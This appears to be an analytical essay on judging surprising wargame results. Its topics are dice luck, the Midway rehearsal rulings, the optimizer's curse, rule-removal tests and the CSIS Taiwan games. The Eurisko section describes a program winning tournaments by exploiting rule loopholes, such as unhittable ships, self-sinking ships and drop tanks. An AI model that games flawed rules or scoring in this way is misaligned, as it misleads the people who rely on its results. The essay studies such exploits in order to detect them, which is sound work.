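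But the 3 in 10,000 chance applies to five particular rolls. If Red rolls 50 times in a game, the chance of five straight hits somewhere in it is about 1.2 per cent. Over 20 such games, it rises to about one in five. A college that runs many games should expect to see a streak like this now and then, and people will probably talk about that game more than the others.

Rubel also questions what the die represents. He imagines an anti-ship missile with an 80 per cent chance of hitting, although its machinery works 99 per cent of the time. The 19-point gap covers factors such as operator error and skilful manoeuvring by the target. A run of lucky rolls then implies a run of exceptional brilliance or incompetence, which may have nothing to do with the purpose of the game. He thinks the real chance of so many unmodelled factors occurring together is probably far smaller than 3 in 10,000.

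That may be wrong, because the die makes every shot independent, while real failures often share a cause. Suppose Red's missiles normally hit 20 per cent of the time, but on one day in a hundred a radar fault leaves Blue's whole fleet defenceless and 90 per cent of the missiles hit. Five straight hits would then occur about 6 times in 1,000, roughly twenty times as often as with the die. The streak in the student game is no evidence that such a fault exists, but it might prompt someone to ask whether a single fault could disable all of Blue's defences. Engineers could investigate that without another game.

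Rubel notes that analysts can run a computer simulation of a campaign hundreds or thousands of times to see how unusual a result is, whereas most wargames happen only once. An evaluator can still keep the players' orders fixed and reroll the dice, at least until the results would have led the players to give different orders. Even if Red loses all of 20 reruns, its true chance of winning could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 straight losses, the limit falls to about 1 per cent.

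Designers can also replace dice with a table that always gives the same result for the same ratio of forces. This removes the luck of the roll, but any error in the table will recur in every game.

### The Japanese games before Midway

In the first days of May 1942, Japan's Combined Fleet held a wargame aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse its plan to capture Midway. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, Isoroku Yamamoto, presided. Two officers who took part, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, later described the game in a book about the battle. A hobbyist's blog, *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), reprints the passage.

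In the game, land-based American aircraft bombed the Japanese carriers while the carriers' planes were away attacking Midway. Okumiya, an umpire, threw the dice, ruled that the Americans had scored nine hits, and listed the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* as sunk. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which left *Kaga* sunk and *Akagi* slightly damaged. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the games, which covered the invasions of New Caledonia and Fiji.

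Many writers treat this ruling as a classic case of a commander rigging a game. Rubel defends it as a way of keeping a capabilities game from becoming a dice game, since level bombers rarely hit ships. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) supports him with evidence from the real battle, where B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers without hitting any.

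However, the passage by Fuchida and Okumiya refers only to land-based aircraft, without giving their type, so Rubel's defence depends on a reasonable inference. According to the blog, the only bomber squadron the Japanese expected on Midway was an army one. The island actually had dive-bombers and torpedo planes too, and none of its aircraft did significant damage to the carriers. Although the battle was only one trial, it suggests that nine hits were a freak result.

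However, Ugaki may not have intervened for Rubel's reason. Fuchida and Okumiya report that he also changed the results of air combat, always in Japan's favour. Fair dice should sometimes produce freak results that favour Japan, so an umpire who wanted only to remove freak results would sometimes have ruled against Japan. If their account is accurate, the air combat rulings are better evidence of bias than the ruling on the carriers.

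Their account may not be accurate. In the monograph *Improving Operational Wargaming* (2016), US Air Force officer Hanson notes that the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully accuse Fuchida of misrepresenting events to suit his agenda. The blog's author suspects that the two officers wanted to shift blame for the defeat onto Ugaki. The museum says that Fuchida is the only eyewitness source for the story, but his co-author, Okumiya, threw the dice. Okumiya was well placed to know what happened, but he was hardly impartial.

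How bad the ruling looks also depends on the purpose of the game. A speaker in a Hoover Institution talk contrasts the American naval games at Newport, which always had two sides and taught students to outthink an enemy, with Japan's game before Midway, in which officers carried out their own plan and then asked what could go wrong. There is less reason to keep an improbable hit in such a rehearsal, since nobody is using the score to predict who would win, but there is still good reason to keep the questions that come up.

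The possibility of an American carrier ambush came up in the Japanese game, and Rubel thinks the planners ignored it. In *The Art of Wargaming*, Peter Perla also considers this the real failure and points out that Ugaki himself repeated the warning. Galarneau (1991) quotes the passage in the online post *Japanese Midway Wargame*.

Hanson gives a different account, in which Yamamoto asked the question himself. The air officer of Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, the carrier commander, replied with a familiar motto meaning roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto was not satisfied and told Nagumo to hold back half of his level bombers, armed with torpedoes, in case the American carriers arrived early. If Hanson is right, the game led to a precaution, which Nagumo's force then failed to follow. There is no sign in either version that the Japanese arranged the more extensive searches that Rubel thinks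 the question should have prompted.

In a more damaging story, the officer playing the Americans did bring his carriers in early and badly damaged Nagumo's force, but an umpire ruled the move "impossible". Hanson accepts this as a separate incident. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, an official US Navy history page, adds that the player did exactly what the American admiral Chester Nimitz later did. Overruling this move would be harder to defend than reducing the hits, because the player's decision, rather than a lucky roll, had put the American carriers there.

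However, the evidence for this incident is poor. The blog traces it to a pamphlet that Masataka Chihaya, a former Japanese naval officer, wrote in 1946. Chihaya told the story secondhand and did not say when in the games it happened. Fuchida and Okumiya do not mention it, even though it would have supported their complaint about rigged games.

The blog, drawing on Parshall and Tully, also describes a later game on 25 May in which the American carriers did come out to fight. The Americans lost both their carriers, while Japan had one sunk and two damaged. Apparently nobody overruled this result, which counts against the idea that Ugaki erased every unwelcome outcome. The Japanese still went ahead with the plan.

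On 4 June, American aircraft sank *Akagi*, *Kaga* and two other carriers, which is probably why people often say the game predicted the battle. That match does not show that the dice were right, since dive-bombers from American carriers sank the ships, not bombers from Midway. The game's more useful warning was that an attack could arrive while the Japanese planes were away. The players' orders created that situation regardless of the dice, so Ugaki could have rejected all nine hits and still acted on the warning.

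### The best of many tries

Selection is harder to notice than a lucky streak, because the evaluator may not see the plans that did worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose three plans are equally good, and an analyst scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that is as likely to lower the score as raise it. The plan with the highest score is usually one whose error raised it, and on average it looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. This average rises to 1.54 for the best of ten plans, about 2.5 for the best of 100, 3.2 for the best of 1,000 and 4.9 for the best of a million.

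*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers plans of different quality. The analyst chooses the plan with the highest score, so its score is at least as high as that of the plan that is really best. Its true value is no higher than the best plan's. The chosen plan's score must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as the best plan's score exceeds its own. Because the scores are unbiased, this excess averages zero for the best plan, so it must average zero or more for the chosen plan.

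A plan with an inflated score can still be the right choice. If the true values of three plans are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, but the chosen plan's score is still 0.54 standard deviations too high on average. With a gap of three standard deviations, the inflation nearly disappears. Smith and Winkler originally reported the 0.54 figure as 0.22, and corrected it in 2007 after a consultant pointed out an error in their simulation.

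When an AI tests many strategies, luck alone can make some of them look strong. Suppose it tests 1,000 plans, each with a true win rate of 50 per cent, by playing 25 simulated games with each. The standard deviation of a plan's measured win rate is 10 percentage points, and the best plan will typically appear to win a little over 80 per cent of its games. A plan chosen in advance would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of winning 20 or more of its 25 games, but among 1,000 plans we should expect about two such results from luck alone.

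An AI that tries a million lines of play has many more chances to find a lucky one, but the size of the bias also depends on how accurately it scores each line. If it played 10,000 games with every line, the standard deviation of each score would be only half a point, and the best of a million equal lines would look about 2.4 points too good. The lines may also share most of their moves, which would make their errors positively correlated. Smith and Winkler show that this kind of correlation reduces the bias, since a score that is too high for one option is then probably too high for the others. The figure of 4.9 standard deviations is therefore too high for many real searches. To estimate the bias, an evaluator needs to know how many lines the AI tried, how similar they were and how many games it played with each.

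A plan can also outscore a better one just because its score is less certain, as titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Suppose a conventional plan is worth 60 points and its score has a standard deviation of 2, while a strange plan is worth 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The strange plan will get the higher score about three times in ten. Designers usually check their models against familiar tactics, so the errors are likely to be larger for unfamiliar ones. A search for the highest score will therefore favour surprising strategies even when they are no better.

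People select results too. A war college may play dozens of games and brief its sponsor on the most striking one, and writers are more likely to retell a game in which the weaker side won. Even if each game had only one plan, an evaluator who hears about a famous upset should ask how many unremarkable games were played alongside it.

Smith and Winkler propose treating a high score sceptically and combining it with a prior estimate, meaning what the analyst expected before seeing the score. Suppose plans of this type average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10. A plan that scores 80 then has an expected true value of only 56. But Ben-Haim asks where the analyst should get these probabilities. This is harder for a new kind of strategy, because a prior based on ordinary plans would also lower the estimate for a real breakthrough.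 If simulated games are easy to run, testing the plan again is better than arguing about the prior.

### Rerunning the winner

The evaluator should keep the winning plan unchanged, run it many times with fresh random draws, and discard the score that led to its selection. In the example of the 1,000 plans, 400 new games would probably put the winning plan's measured win rate within 5 percentage points of its true value of 50 per cent. The new score is an unbiased estimate of the plan's performance in that simulation, because the new draws did not affect which plan was chosen. But if the evaluator reruns the top 100 plans and reports the best of the new scores, that score will have the same bias on a smaller scale.

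Rerunning a plan with new random draws does not correct for flaws in the model. A plan's score is the sum of its real value, the model's error about that plan, and the luck of the draws. Only the luck changes in a rerun, but selection favours plans that benefit from either luck or model error.

Suppose that 1,000 plans have the same real value, and that model error and luck vary independently from plan to plan, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the top plan's score will be about 46 points too high, half from luck and half from model error. Rerunning the plan removes the half from luck, about 23 points. The other 23 points remain even after a million reruns, when the score will look very reliable.

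A flaw that helps every plan equally would not affect which one wins. Flaws that help only a few plans are dangerous because a large search is likely to find those plans. In the RAND simulation that underrated Blue's aircraft at night, a Red plan to operate only in the dark would have kept its advantage whatever the random draws. The NAVTAG officer could have repeated his trick with the clock in every game. An evaluator has to change the suspect rule or assumption to expose errors like these.

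## Finding the rule a win depends on: the Eurisko fleets

To apply the rule-removal test, the evaluator first lists every rule that the winning side's moves relied on, including the rules for scoring and ending the game, which have decided some surprising wins at Go. The evaluator then writes down what each rule represents. If a missile turret weighs one ton in the game, that figure represents the weight of a real turret, which an engineer could check. If the turret never runs out of missiles, the rule represents nothing real, although the designer may have wanted to save players some bookkeeping, and the evaluator should suspect that a win relying on it is an exploit.

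The evaluator then corrects the suspect rules, first one at a time and then together. A fleet that wins 90 per cent of its games might still win 85 per cent if the evaluator corrects either of two rules, but only 30 per cent if the evaluator corrects both. Either flaw alone is enough to win almost as often, so testing the rules only one at a time would miss both. Other exploits need two flaws at once, and correcting either one stops them. Five suspect rules give 32 versions of the game, which a computer can easily test. With human players, evaluators will probably have to settle for correcting each rule alone and then all of them together.

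### Replaying and re-planning

There are two ways to play a corrected version. One is a replay, in which both sides repeat their original moves and only the rule changes. The expert who rescored the 2002 strike on Blue's fleet without the air-launched missiles did roughly this. A replay shows whether the original win would have happened without the rule.

Alternatively, both sides can re-optimise by learning the corrected rules and planning again from the start. This shows whether a sensible player would still choose the strategy and whether it would beat an opponent who also knew the new rules.

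Replaying a battle under a changed rule can give a different answer from letting players redesign their fleets for it, and the difference can go in either direction. Suppose the evaluator limits each missile launcher to ten shots, and the winning fleet runs out on turn eleven and loses. The replay shows that this win depended on unlimited missiles, but a designer who knew about the limit might have bought a small magazine and won anyway. If the evaluator instead makes heavy guns sturdier, the fleet may still win the replay because its opponents chose their guns under the old rule. Given the chance to redesign, they might buy more heavy guns and beat it.

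Both sides need the chance to re-plan, since giving it to only one would favour that side. Even then, the result is harder to interpret than that of a replay. If the fleet loses, the strategy may be bad, or its designer may have adapted more slowly than the opponent. It therefore makes sense to replay first, to find out which rules mattered, and then re-optimise.

### A trillion credits and 96 ships

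Game Designers' Workshop, the publisher of the science-fiction game Traveller, ran national tournaments for a version called Trillion Credit Squadron. Each entrant designed a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than 100 pages of rules. The fleets then fought a six-round knockout. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, describes how fleets designed with his program Eurisko won the tournaments at the Origins games convention in 1981 and 1982.

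Lenat typed 146 concepts from the game into the program, such as armour, agility and types of weapon, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko varied the design, simulated a battle between two versions, and looked for a general rule that would have picked the winner. It checked candidate rules against earlier battles and used the successful ones to guide later changes. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports about 10,000 simulated battles. That fits the 1,300 hours of computing that Lenat reports, which works out to about eight minutes a battle.

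The game's designers had run their own optimisation and concluded that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet. Most entrants brought something similar, with one enormous gun on each ship, light armour and many laser-type weapons. Lenat's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of which were slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. The rest were larger ships and a few small craft for special purposes.

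Lenat reported that in a typical battle, the 20 opposing ships sank about 15 of his in the first exchange of fire and lost five of their own. After the second exchange, he had 70 ships and the opponent had 11. After two more, he had 46 and the opponent had one, and the fifth exchange ended the battle. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up after a round or two.

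The final was different because the other finalist had also brought heavily armoured ships with few large guns. Lenat pointed out that if he started losing, he could leave one tiny, very agile ship in the front line, where the other fleet could not hit it. The rest of his ships would withdraw, repair themselves and start the battle again. He could repeat this until he was winning. The opponent checked the figures and surrendered.

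The Eurisko record is unusually well suited to a replay. Lenat says that most battles were tactically trivial and that the designs decided them, so a fleet list contains nearly everything an evaluator would need to hold fixed. Wins with and without the special ships need separate tests, because those ships did not fight until the final.

### Which rules the fleet relied on

The best guide to the suspect rules is *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), in which Housman, who helped run the tournaments, reviewed the problems of the first season and proposed corrections. The surviving copy, from an archive of Stanford computer files, is a draft with comments by two reviewers, so it doesn't show which changes the organisers adopted.

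Housman thought missiles were "easily the greatest" problem. They cost nothing and weighed nothing, and a launcher never ran out. He proposed giving each launcher ten missiles and storing any others in magazines that added weight.

This flaw probably did not decide the typical battle, even though the fleet was built around missiles. The typical battle lasted five exchanges, so each launcher would have used only half of its ten missiles. The missiles' weight, which Housman gives as 50 kilograms each, would not have mattered much either. If one of the 11,100-ton main ships carried a triple turret for every 100 tons, five shots from every launcher would weigh about 83 tons, or less than 1 per cent of the ship. Unlimited missiles mattered more in long stalemates, and Housman mentions games of more than 400 turns. They also made Lenat's threat in the final more credible, since he was proposing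 to restart the battle as often as necessary.

The win may also have depended on the rule for damage to weapons. A hit normally destroyed one battery, a group of weapons that fire together. But if a ship had only one battery of some type, a hit lowered that battery's rating by one step instead. Housman complained that designers were buying single batteries just to exploit this. Lenat confirms that the lone laser on most of his ships was there to absorb damage. In *HG Starships*, a 1995 discussion among players, Munn, Clark and colleagues explain why it worked. The defender chose which weapon took the hit, so the weak extra weapons were, as one player put it, really armour.

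This feature has no real counterpart, because captains cannot choose which part of the ship a missile strikes, but its effect may have been modest. The fleet list in the players' discussion gives each main ship a laser battery rated three and an energy-weapon battery rated four. Together they could absorb seven hits before the ship lost a missile battery, but only two under Housman's correction, which destroys a turret battery with one hit. Lenat says each ship had about 50 batteries, so the correction would leave a ship unable to fire after roughly a tenth fewer hits.

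The nearly unhittable ship is a much clearer exploit. Small, agile craft are harder to hit in reality too, but the game's modifiers could add up until a hit was impossible. Eurisko came across the idea when the enemy could not destroy a lifeboat, the only survivor of a beaten fleet. The trick also depended on the rules for repairs, which Housman called "unrealistically rapid". Correcting either the hit modifiers or the repair rules would have ruined it. The organisers banned repairs during battle for 1982, and Lenat agrees that the unhittable ship then had almost no value.

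Even under the original rules, the trick was partly an opponent exploit. Lenat had brought a few ships with a single huge, easily aimed weapon in case somebody else had the same idea, but nobody else had a similar ship. In a forum discussion that included the player Spinward Flow, one participant argued that a few missile bays or heavy accelerators would also have destroyed the screening ship.

Other features exploited details of the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. The ships also depended on external fuel tanks that they dropped before fighting. A player in the 1995 discussion noticed that the ships could not leave afterwards without those tanks. An enemy could destroy the tanks, withdraw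 and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. This weakness did not matter in a tournament, where play ended with the battle.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes two more such designs, both from a general heuristic about making one thing fill two roles. Fighters normally needed a carrier, but Eurisko gave them just enough equipment to reach the battle alone, which they then jettisoned. The rules also required each fleet to keep some fuel ships in the rear. Lenat used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers outlawed the first design and slowed the swaps.

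### Many cheap ships against a few costly ones

Lenat concluded that Eurisko had found "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights". His judgement carries weight because he had good reason to claim more. But he was judging the findings as a group, and the idea behind the main fleet needs a separate test.

In *Eurisko and TCS*, an online discussion of the tournaments, Pete attributes the fleet's success to Lanchester's square law and considers only the lifeboat trick unfair. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the law in the 1910s. If every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Doubling the number of ships therefore quadruples a fleet's strength, while doubling the effectiveness of each ship only doubles it.

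Lenat's figures allow a rough check of the law. In the first exchange, each of the 20 large opposing ships sank 0.75 ships on average. If the 75 small armoured ships did all the firing on the other side, each sank about 0.067, so a large ship had about eleven times the firepower of a small one. Under the law, the large ships' strength was 0.75 × 20², or 300, and the small ships' strength was 0.067 × 75², or about 375. The law predicts that about 34 of the 75 would survive, but Lenat's figures imply 25, so it is only roughly right here.

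A lead of 375 to 300 is not large. The corrections above for missile weight and absorbing damage would probably not have closed it, even together. But if some correction made each small ship 12 per cent more expensive, the same money would buy only 67, and the two fleets would be about equal.

Housman also proposed a correction that would have helped the small ships' opponents. A large gun mounted along the length of a ship lost its power too quickly when the ship was hit, which made such guns a poor buy. If that rule was wrong, part of the small ships' success came from an artifact that weakened their opponents. Replaying the battles with sturdier guns would show how much. Letting entrants redesign their fleets might matter more, since they could have built quite different ones if they had known the guns would last.

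The square law also depends on every ship being able to fire. Trillion Credit Squadron had almost no manoeuvre, and a fleet lined up in front of its reserve. Real ships have to come within range, and 75 of them may get in each other's way or arrive a few at a time, so their numbers would count for less. Before applying the idea to a real navy, an evaluator would need to check whether all its ships could fire.

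The rule that restored each fleet after every battle mattered too. Lenat's fleet lost 50 ships in its typical win. Without replacements, the remaining 25 armoured ships would have had a strength of about 42 against the 300 of a fresh opponent. The design could win one battle but would have been poorly suited to a war of six. Other fleets would also have carried their losses forward, so it is hard to guess who would have won the tournament.

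Part of the fleet's success also came from an opponent exploit. After dozens of simulated battles, Eurisko had found that enough armour made a ship immune to energy weapons. Most of the other entrants had loaded their ships with these weapons, but they could have chosen others once they knew to expect heavy armour.

Many cheap, hardened ships could therefore beat a few costly ones outside the game by the same mechanism, but the tournament can't show how often they would. The idea remains a plausible hypothesis, with a narrow margin even in the game that produced it. Some players doubted that it would work under different rules. In the 1995 discussion, one guessed that the fleet would lose in a campaign whose referee had amended the rules to allow anything that made sense, but nobody reported trying it.

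### New rules and a different fleet in 1982

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove what Eurisko had found, and every entrant could design a new fleet. The tournament thus became an unplanned experiment in re-optimising fleets for changed rules.

Lenat's second fleet was nearly the opposite of his first. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, and one key ship had great offensive power but practically no defence. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had the year before, but it won the tournament, and the opponent in the final again resigned without firing a shot.

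Lenat writes that the rule corrections introduced "more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated." Under the new rules, a fleet's overall agility mattered, and a damaged ship reduced it. Eurisko had damaged ships fire on themselves and sink to keep the rest of the fleet agile.

Two wins in a row are strong evidence that the searcher was good at this game. An entrant with an even chance in every battle would win a six-round knockout one time in 64, and two in a row about one time in 4,096. The second win also shows that something carried over from the first year. Lenat says that many of the specific designs had become illegal or useless but that most of the general heuristics still worked. One was to choose a value near an extreme but not at it, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100.

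The second win does little to show whether the first fleet was sound, because a searcher good at finding loopholes would probably win under both sets of rules, and so would one good at finding sound designs. If anything, the designer's decision to drop heavy armour when the rules changed counts against the first strategy. But the game's assumed level of technology also rose that year, so the corrected rules may not have been the only reason for the change.

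The features the two fleets shared are more informative. Neither fleet relied on the large guns that other entrants favoured, even though the organisers had made those guns much cheaper in 1982. The 1982 fleet still used many small weapons, despite a change that should have worked against them, but it no longer favoured armour. This is some evidence that the preference for small weapons did not depend on one particular rule. However, the evidence comes from only two versions of the same game, and any flaw that both versions shared would have helped both fleets.

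Lenat may also have had more warning than the story usually suggests. He told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. But the Stanford copy of Housman's draft comes from Lenat's files and is dated 4 February 1982, five months earlier. It is unclear whether he used it to prepare, but if he did, the win is less impressive as a feat of rapid adaptation.

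### Doubts about the designer and the fleets

Lenat read the program's results every morning, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent, though he credited the program with all the innovative designs. Later accounts give the program more credit. *How David beats Goliath* (2009), a blog post with excerpts from a *New Yorker* article by Malcolm Gladwell, quotes Gladwell as saying that Lenat did not steer the program. Lenat's own paper is the better source because it is closer to the events and less flattering to his invention. One participant in Pete's discussion suspected that the idea of using drop tanks was also Lenat's.

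How the credit should be divided matters to anyone who cites Eurisko as evidence of what AI could do in 1981, but it doesn't affect whether the fleet relied on bad rules.

Disagreements about what the fleet contained are more serious for a rule-removal test. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them heavily armoured and able to move, but a Gladwell passage that Koster quotes in *How David Beats Goliath* says Eurisko's solution was to send "a thousand defenseless and immobile ships into battle". Even Lenat's paper differs slightly from the published list. He describes one tiny defensive ship with no weapons, and says that the lifeboat that inspired it had no armour. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, matches this ship to a class of seven small ships that had both heavy armour and missiles. An evaluator who replayed the battles from a retelling would therefore test a different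 fleet from the one that competed. The hobbyist could not find a fleet list for 1982, so it may be impossible to replay that year's win.

Lenat says that a similar fleet, "though not so extreme", took second place in 1981. Its designer had reached much the same main idea, apparently without a program like Eurisko. Two designers working separately are less likely to be misled by the same fluke, so their agreement makes it a little more likely that the idea was good under those rules. It makes the idea no more likely to be realistic, because both had read the same rulebook.

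It also means the final is the battle that most needs replaying. Lenat's main ships beat conventional fleets by fighting, but he won the final, against a fleet like his own, by threatening to use the unhittable ship and the repair rules. If the referee had banned the trick, the two fleets would have had to fight. Pete thinks Lenat may still have won, but we can't tell from the tournament result. *Note to Self* adds that conventional fleets won the two other national tournaments that year, and that there was no play-off between the winners.

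Some people have doubted whether Eurisko did what Lenat described, because for decades nobody else could examine it. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding the program in the Stanford archive in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, along with files related to Traveller. Another enthusiast has since run it with almost no changes. According to *eurisko lives*, a 2024 forum post, the people reviving it promised to release the Traveller material later. With that material, someone could correct the suspect rules one by one and let the program design new fleets under each version, which would be a much better test than the arithmetic possible from Lenat's paper.

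### When a correction adds a new flaw

The self-sinking ships of 1982 show the main limit of the rule-removal test, which is that the corrected rule can itself be wrong. If a strategy fails after the correction, the evaluator may have removed an artifact that helped it or added one that hurts it.

Housman's draft contains a simple example. He writes that 50-kilogram missiles come to 40 per metric ton, but the correct number is 20. He then proposes magazines that hold 30 per ton, which is 50% more than the weight allows. A designer who used these magazines could carry some missiles without counting their weight, just as before.

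His correction for unhittable ships has the less obvious problem of favoring ships with many small weapons. He proposed that a roll of 12 on two dice should always hit a fighter. The chance is only 1 in 36, but it applies to every shot, however weak the weapon. In each round, a ship with one giant gun would get one such chance, while a ship with 50 small missile batteries would get 50 and score at least one hit about three times in four. The rule would have removed one of Eurisko's tricks but rewarded the many small weapons carried by the rest of its fleet.

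One of Housman's two reviewers also pointed out that a proposed rule about concentrated fire might let a player hide a huge warship between two fighters. The other warned that a new way of counting hits on large guns could interact badly with the tournament's method of resolving combat. Housman had tried the changes in consolation rounds, where he says players liked them. But those players may not have been trying to break the rules, and Eurisko's second fleet shows that a determined search could exploit rules the organisers thought they had repaired.

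Evaluators can reduce this risk by having someone search the corrected game for exploits before using it to judge a strategy. They can also base corrections on facts from outside the game, like the weight of a missile, and try more than one version where no such facts exist. For the self-sinking ships, one version might let a fleet leave damaged ships behind, as real fleets sometimes do, and count the ships and their crews as losses. Another might slow the whole fleet to protect the damaged ships. If a strategy wins under both, the evaluator has less reason to worry about which correction is right.

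## Repeating the game with other assumptions and models

Even after an evaluator has ruled out luck and corrected the suspect rules, as in the Eurisko case, some surprising strategies still win. Those wins may depend on numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as how many missiles a warship can stop, or on simplifications that run through the whole game. The evaluator can vary the uncertain numbers and play again, which analysts call sensitivity analysis. If the strategy keeps winning, the next test is to try it in a game or simulation that other people built.

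### How one number can decide a battle

Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer and analyst, devised an equation for battles in which ships fire salvoes of missiles at each other. Each defending ship stops a certain number of missiles, the rest hit, and a ship sinks after a certain number of hits:

ships lost = (missiles fired − defending ships × missiles each ship stops) ÷ hits needed to sink a ship

The answer can't be less than zero or more than the number of ships present.

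In an invented example, Red fires 40 missiles at 12 Blue ships, and two hits sink a ship. If each ship stops three missiles, the fleet stops 36, four get through and Blue loses two ships. If each ship stops only two, 16 get through and Blue loses eight. If each ship can stop four, the fleet can stop up to 48, so Blue loses none. Red's orders are the same in all three cases, so nobody can judge the attack without knowing roughly how many missiles a ship can stop.

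The equation also shows how precisely someone needs to know the number of missiles each ship can stop. Suppose Blue could continue its campaign after losing four ships but not more. Four ships sink if eight missiles get through, so the fleet has to stop 32, or about 2.7 per ship. A trial that puts the figure between one and four would not show whether Blue could continue, but one that puts it above three would show that it could, within this model. The trial would have to match the conditions in the claim, with several missiles arriving together at a ship whose crew had no warning, because a crew that can stop three missiles arriving a minute apart may stop only one if they all arrive at once.

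Other inputs also matter, and their effects depend on one another. If each ship stops three missiles, ten extra missiles raise Blue's losses from two ships to seven. But if the evaluator starts from the case in which each ship stops four, neither firing eight more missiles nor making the ships easier to sink changes the result. Someone who varied one input at a time from that starting point might conclude that the size of the salvo hardly matters. Varying the inputs together is safer. This takes seconds with an equation, but with human players each combination requires another game.

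Changing the inputs can't reveal a mistake in the equation. Hughes's equation assumes that the ships divide up the incoming missiles so that no two fire at the same one. If each ship instead picks three missiles at random, the 12 ships together stop only about 24 different missiles and about 16 get through. The equation then gives eight ships lost instead of two. The equation also assumes that the hits spread evenly. If those 16 hits fall at random, some ships take three or more and others none, and only about five sink. An evaluator would find these errors only by using a model with different assumptions about how ships and missiles choose their targets.

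### CSIS's Taiwan games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has published several series of repeated games about a war over Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the first series, in which CSIS ran a game of an attempted Chinese invasion 24 times. Three of those games used the same base case and the other 21 used different assumptions, according to *CSIS Wargame Analysis* in the newsletter Vermilion China. Rules rather than a referee's opinion decided the results of combat, including how many anti-ship missiles the ships intercepted.

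Cancian and colleagues varied political decisions, the forces available, the rules of engagement, and the competence and weapons of each side. In the base case, they assumed that China's landing forces were as competent as American ones had been in 1944 and 1945. That assumption is generous to an army that has not made a large opposed landing in decades, and it is worth varying because nobody can measure such competence in peacetime. Besides the base case, their scenarios included a pessimistic group, an optimistic group, and one in which Taiwan fought alone.

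In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion. They lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, and China lost heavily too. The heavy losses are a firmer finding than the defenders' victory, because losses were heavy even when the defence succeeded.

The series is better at showing which assumptions change the result than at showing how likely each result is. CSIS chose which assumptions to combine, so "most scenarios" is not a probability. If it had added ten more pessimistic games, China would probably have won a larger share without any change in the real balance of forces. Three plays of the base case are also too few to show much about the role of luck. Even if all three ended the same way, some other result could still have a chance of up to 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

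A later series added nuclear weapons. The report, reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2024), says that neither side could win a complete victory under any circumstances. In seven of the eight cases of nuclear use, the Chinese team used nuclear weapons first, when facing conventional defeat on Taiwan. The report cautions against inferring the probability of nuclear use from these results, since a game that fully represented political leaders might produce a different frequency. The circumstances are more informative than the frequency because they suggest that imminent defeat creates pressure to use nuclear weapons. Another team could test this with different players and rules.

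CSIS's *Lights Out?* (2025) reports 26 blockade games, each of which simulated 20 weeks, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). CSIS (2025) ranked each side's options by severity and combined the two rankings in a grid. China's options ranged from coast guard searches of ships to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases. Players fought 21 of the games on this grid, sometimes with different assumptions in the same cell. CSIS left out cells in which the forces were too unequal to be interesting. Unlike a count of games, a grid like this lets readers see which combinations nobody played.

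CSIS concluded that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain. It also estimated that Taiwan's electricity production might fall to 20 per cent of its pre-blockade level. Analysts can partly check that estimate without another game by comparing Taiwan's fuel stocks and the cargoes that got through with what its power stations need.

The main weakness of the 2023 series is that every run used the same basic rules. If those rules let ships intercept too many missiles, all 24 games would be wrong in the same direction, and varying the other assumptions might not reveal the error. Cancian and colleagues include a section on why their results differ from those of the Pentagon's classified games, and that difference gives an evaluator a reason to look beyond this one model.

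Other teams' games help, but only if their results are comparable. In a written statement to a US House of Representatives committee, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick describe a separate game in which China landed over 30,000 troops in the first three days, with considerable losses. This doesn't necessarily contradict CSIS's result, because an army can land 30,000 troops and still lose the war. Both games suggest that China would suffer considerable losses in an invasion, but they can't be used to check each other on who would finally win unless someone compares them at the same point in the war.

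If umpires decide the results, they are part of the model too, and an evaluator can replace them. The evaluator should first check how often the original umpire changes its own rulings. In Epstein's experiment with AI umpires, switching to a different AI changed the outcome only about 3 percentage points more often than asking the same AI twice. When the AIs used their own judgement, most of the changes would therefore have happened without a new umpire.

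### Why agreement between models counts

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what we learn when several models give the same answer. In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins made the best-known case for relying on such agreement. He argued that every model of a living population contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

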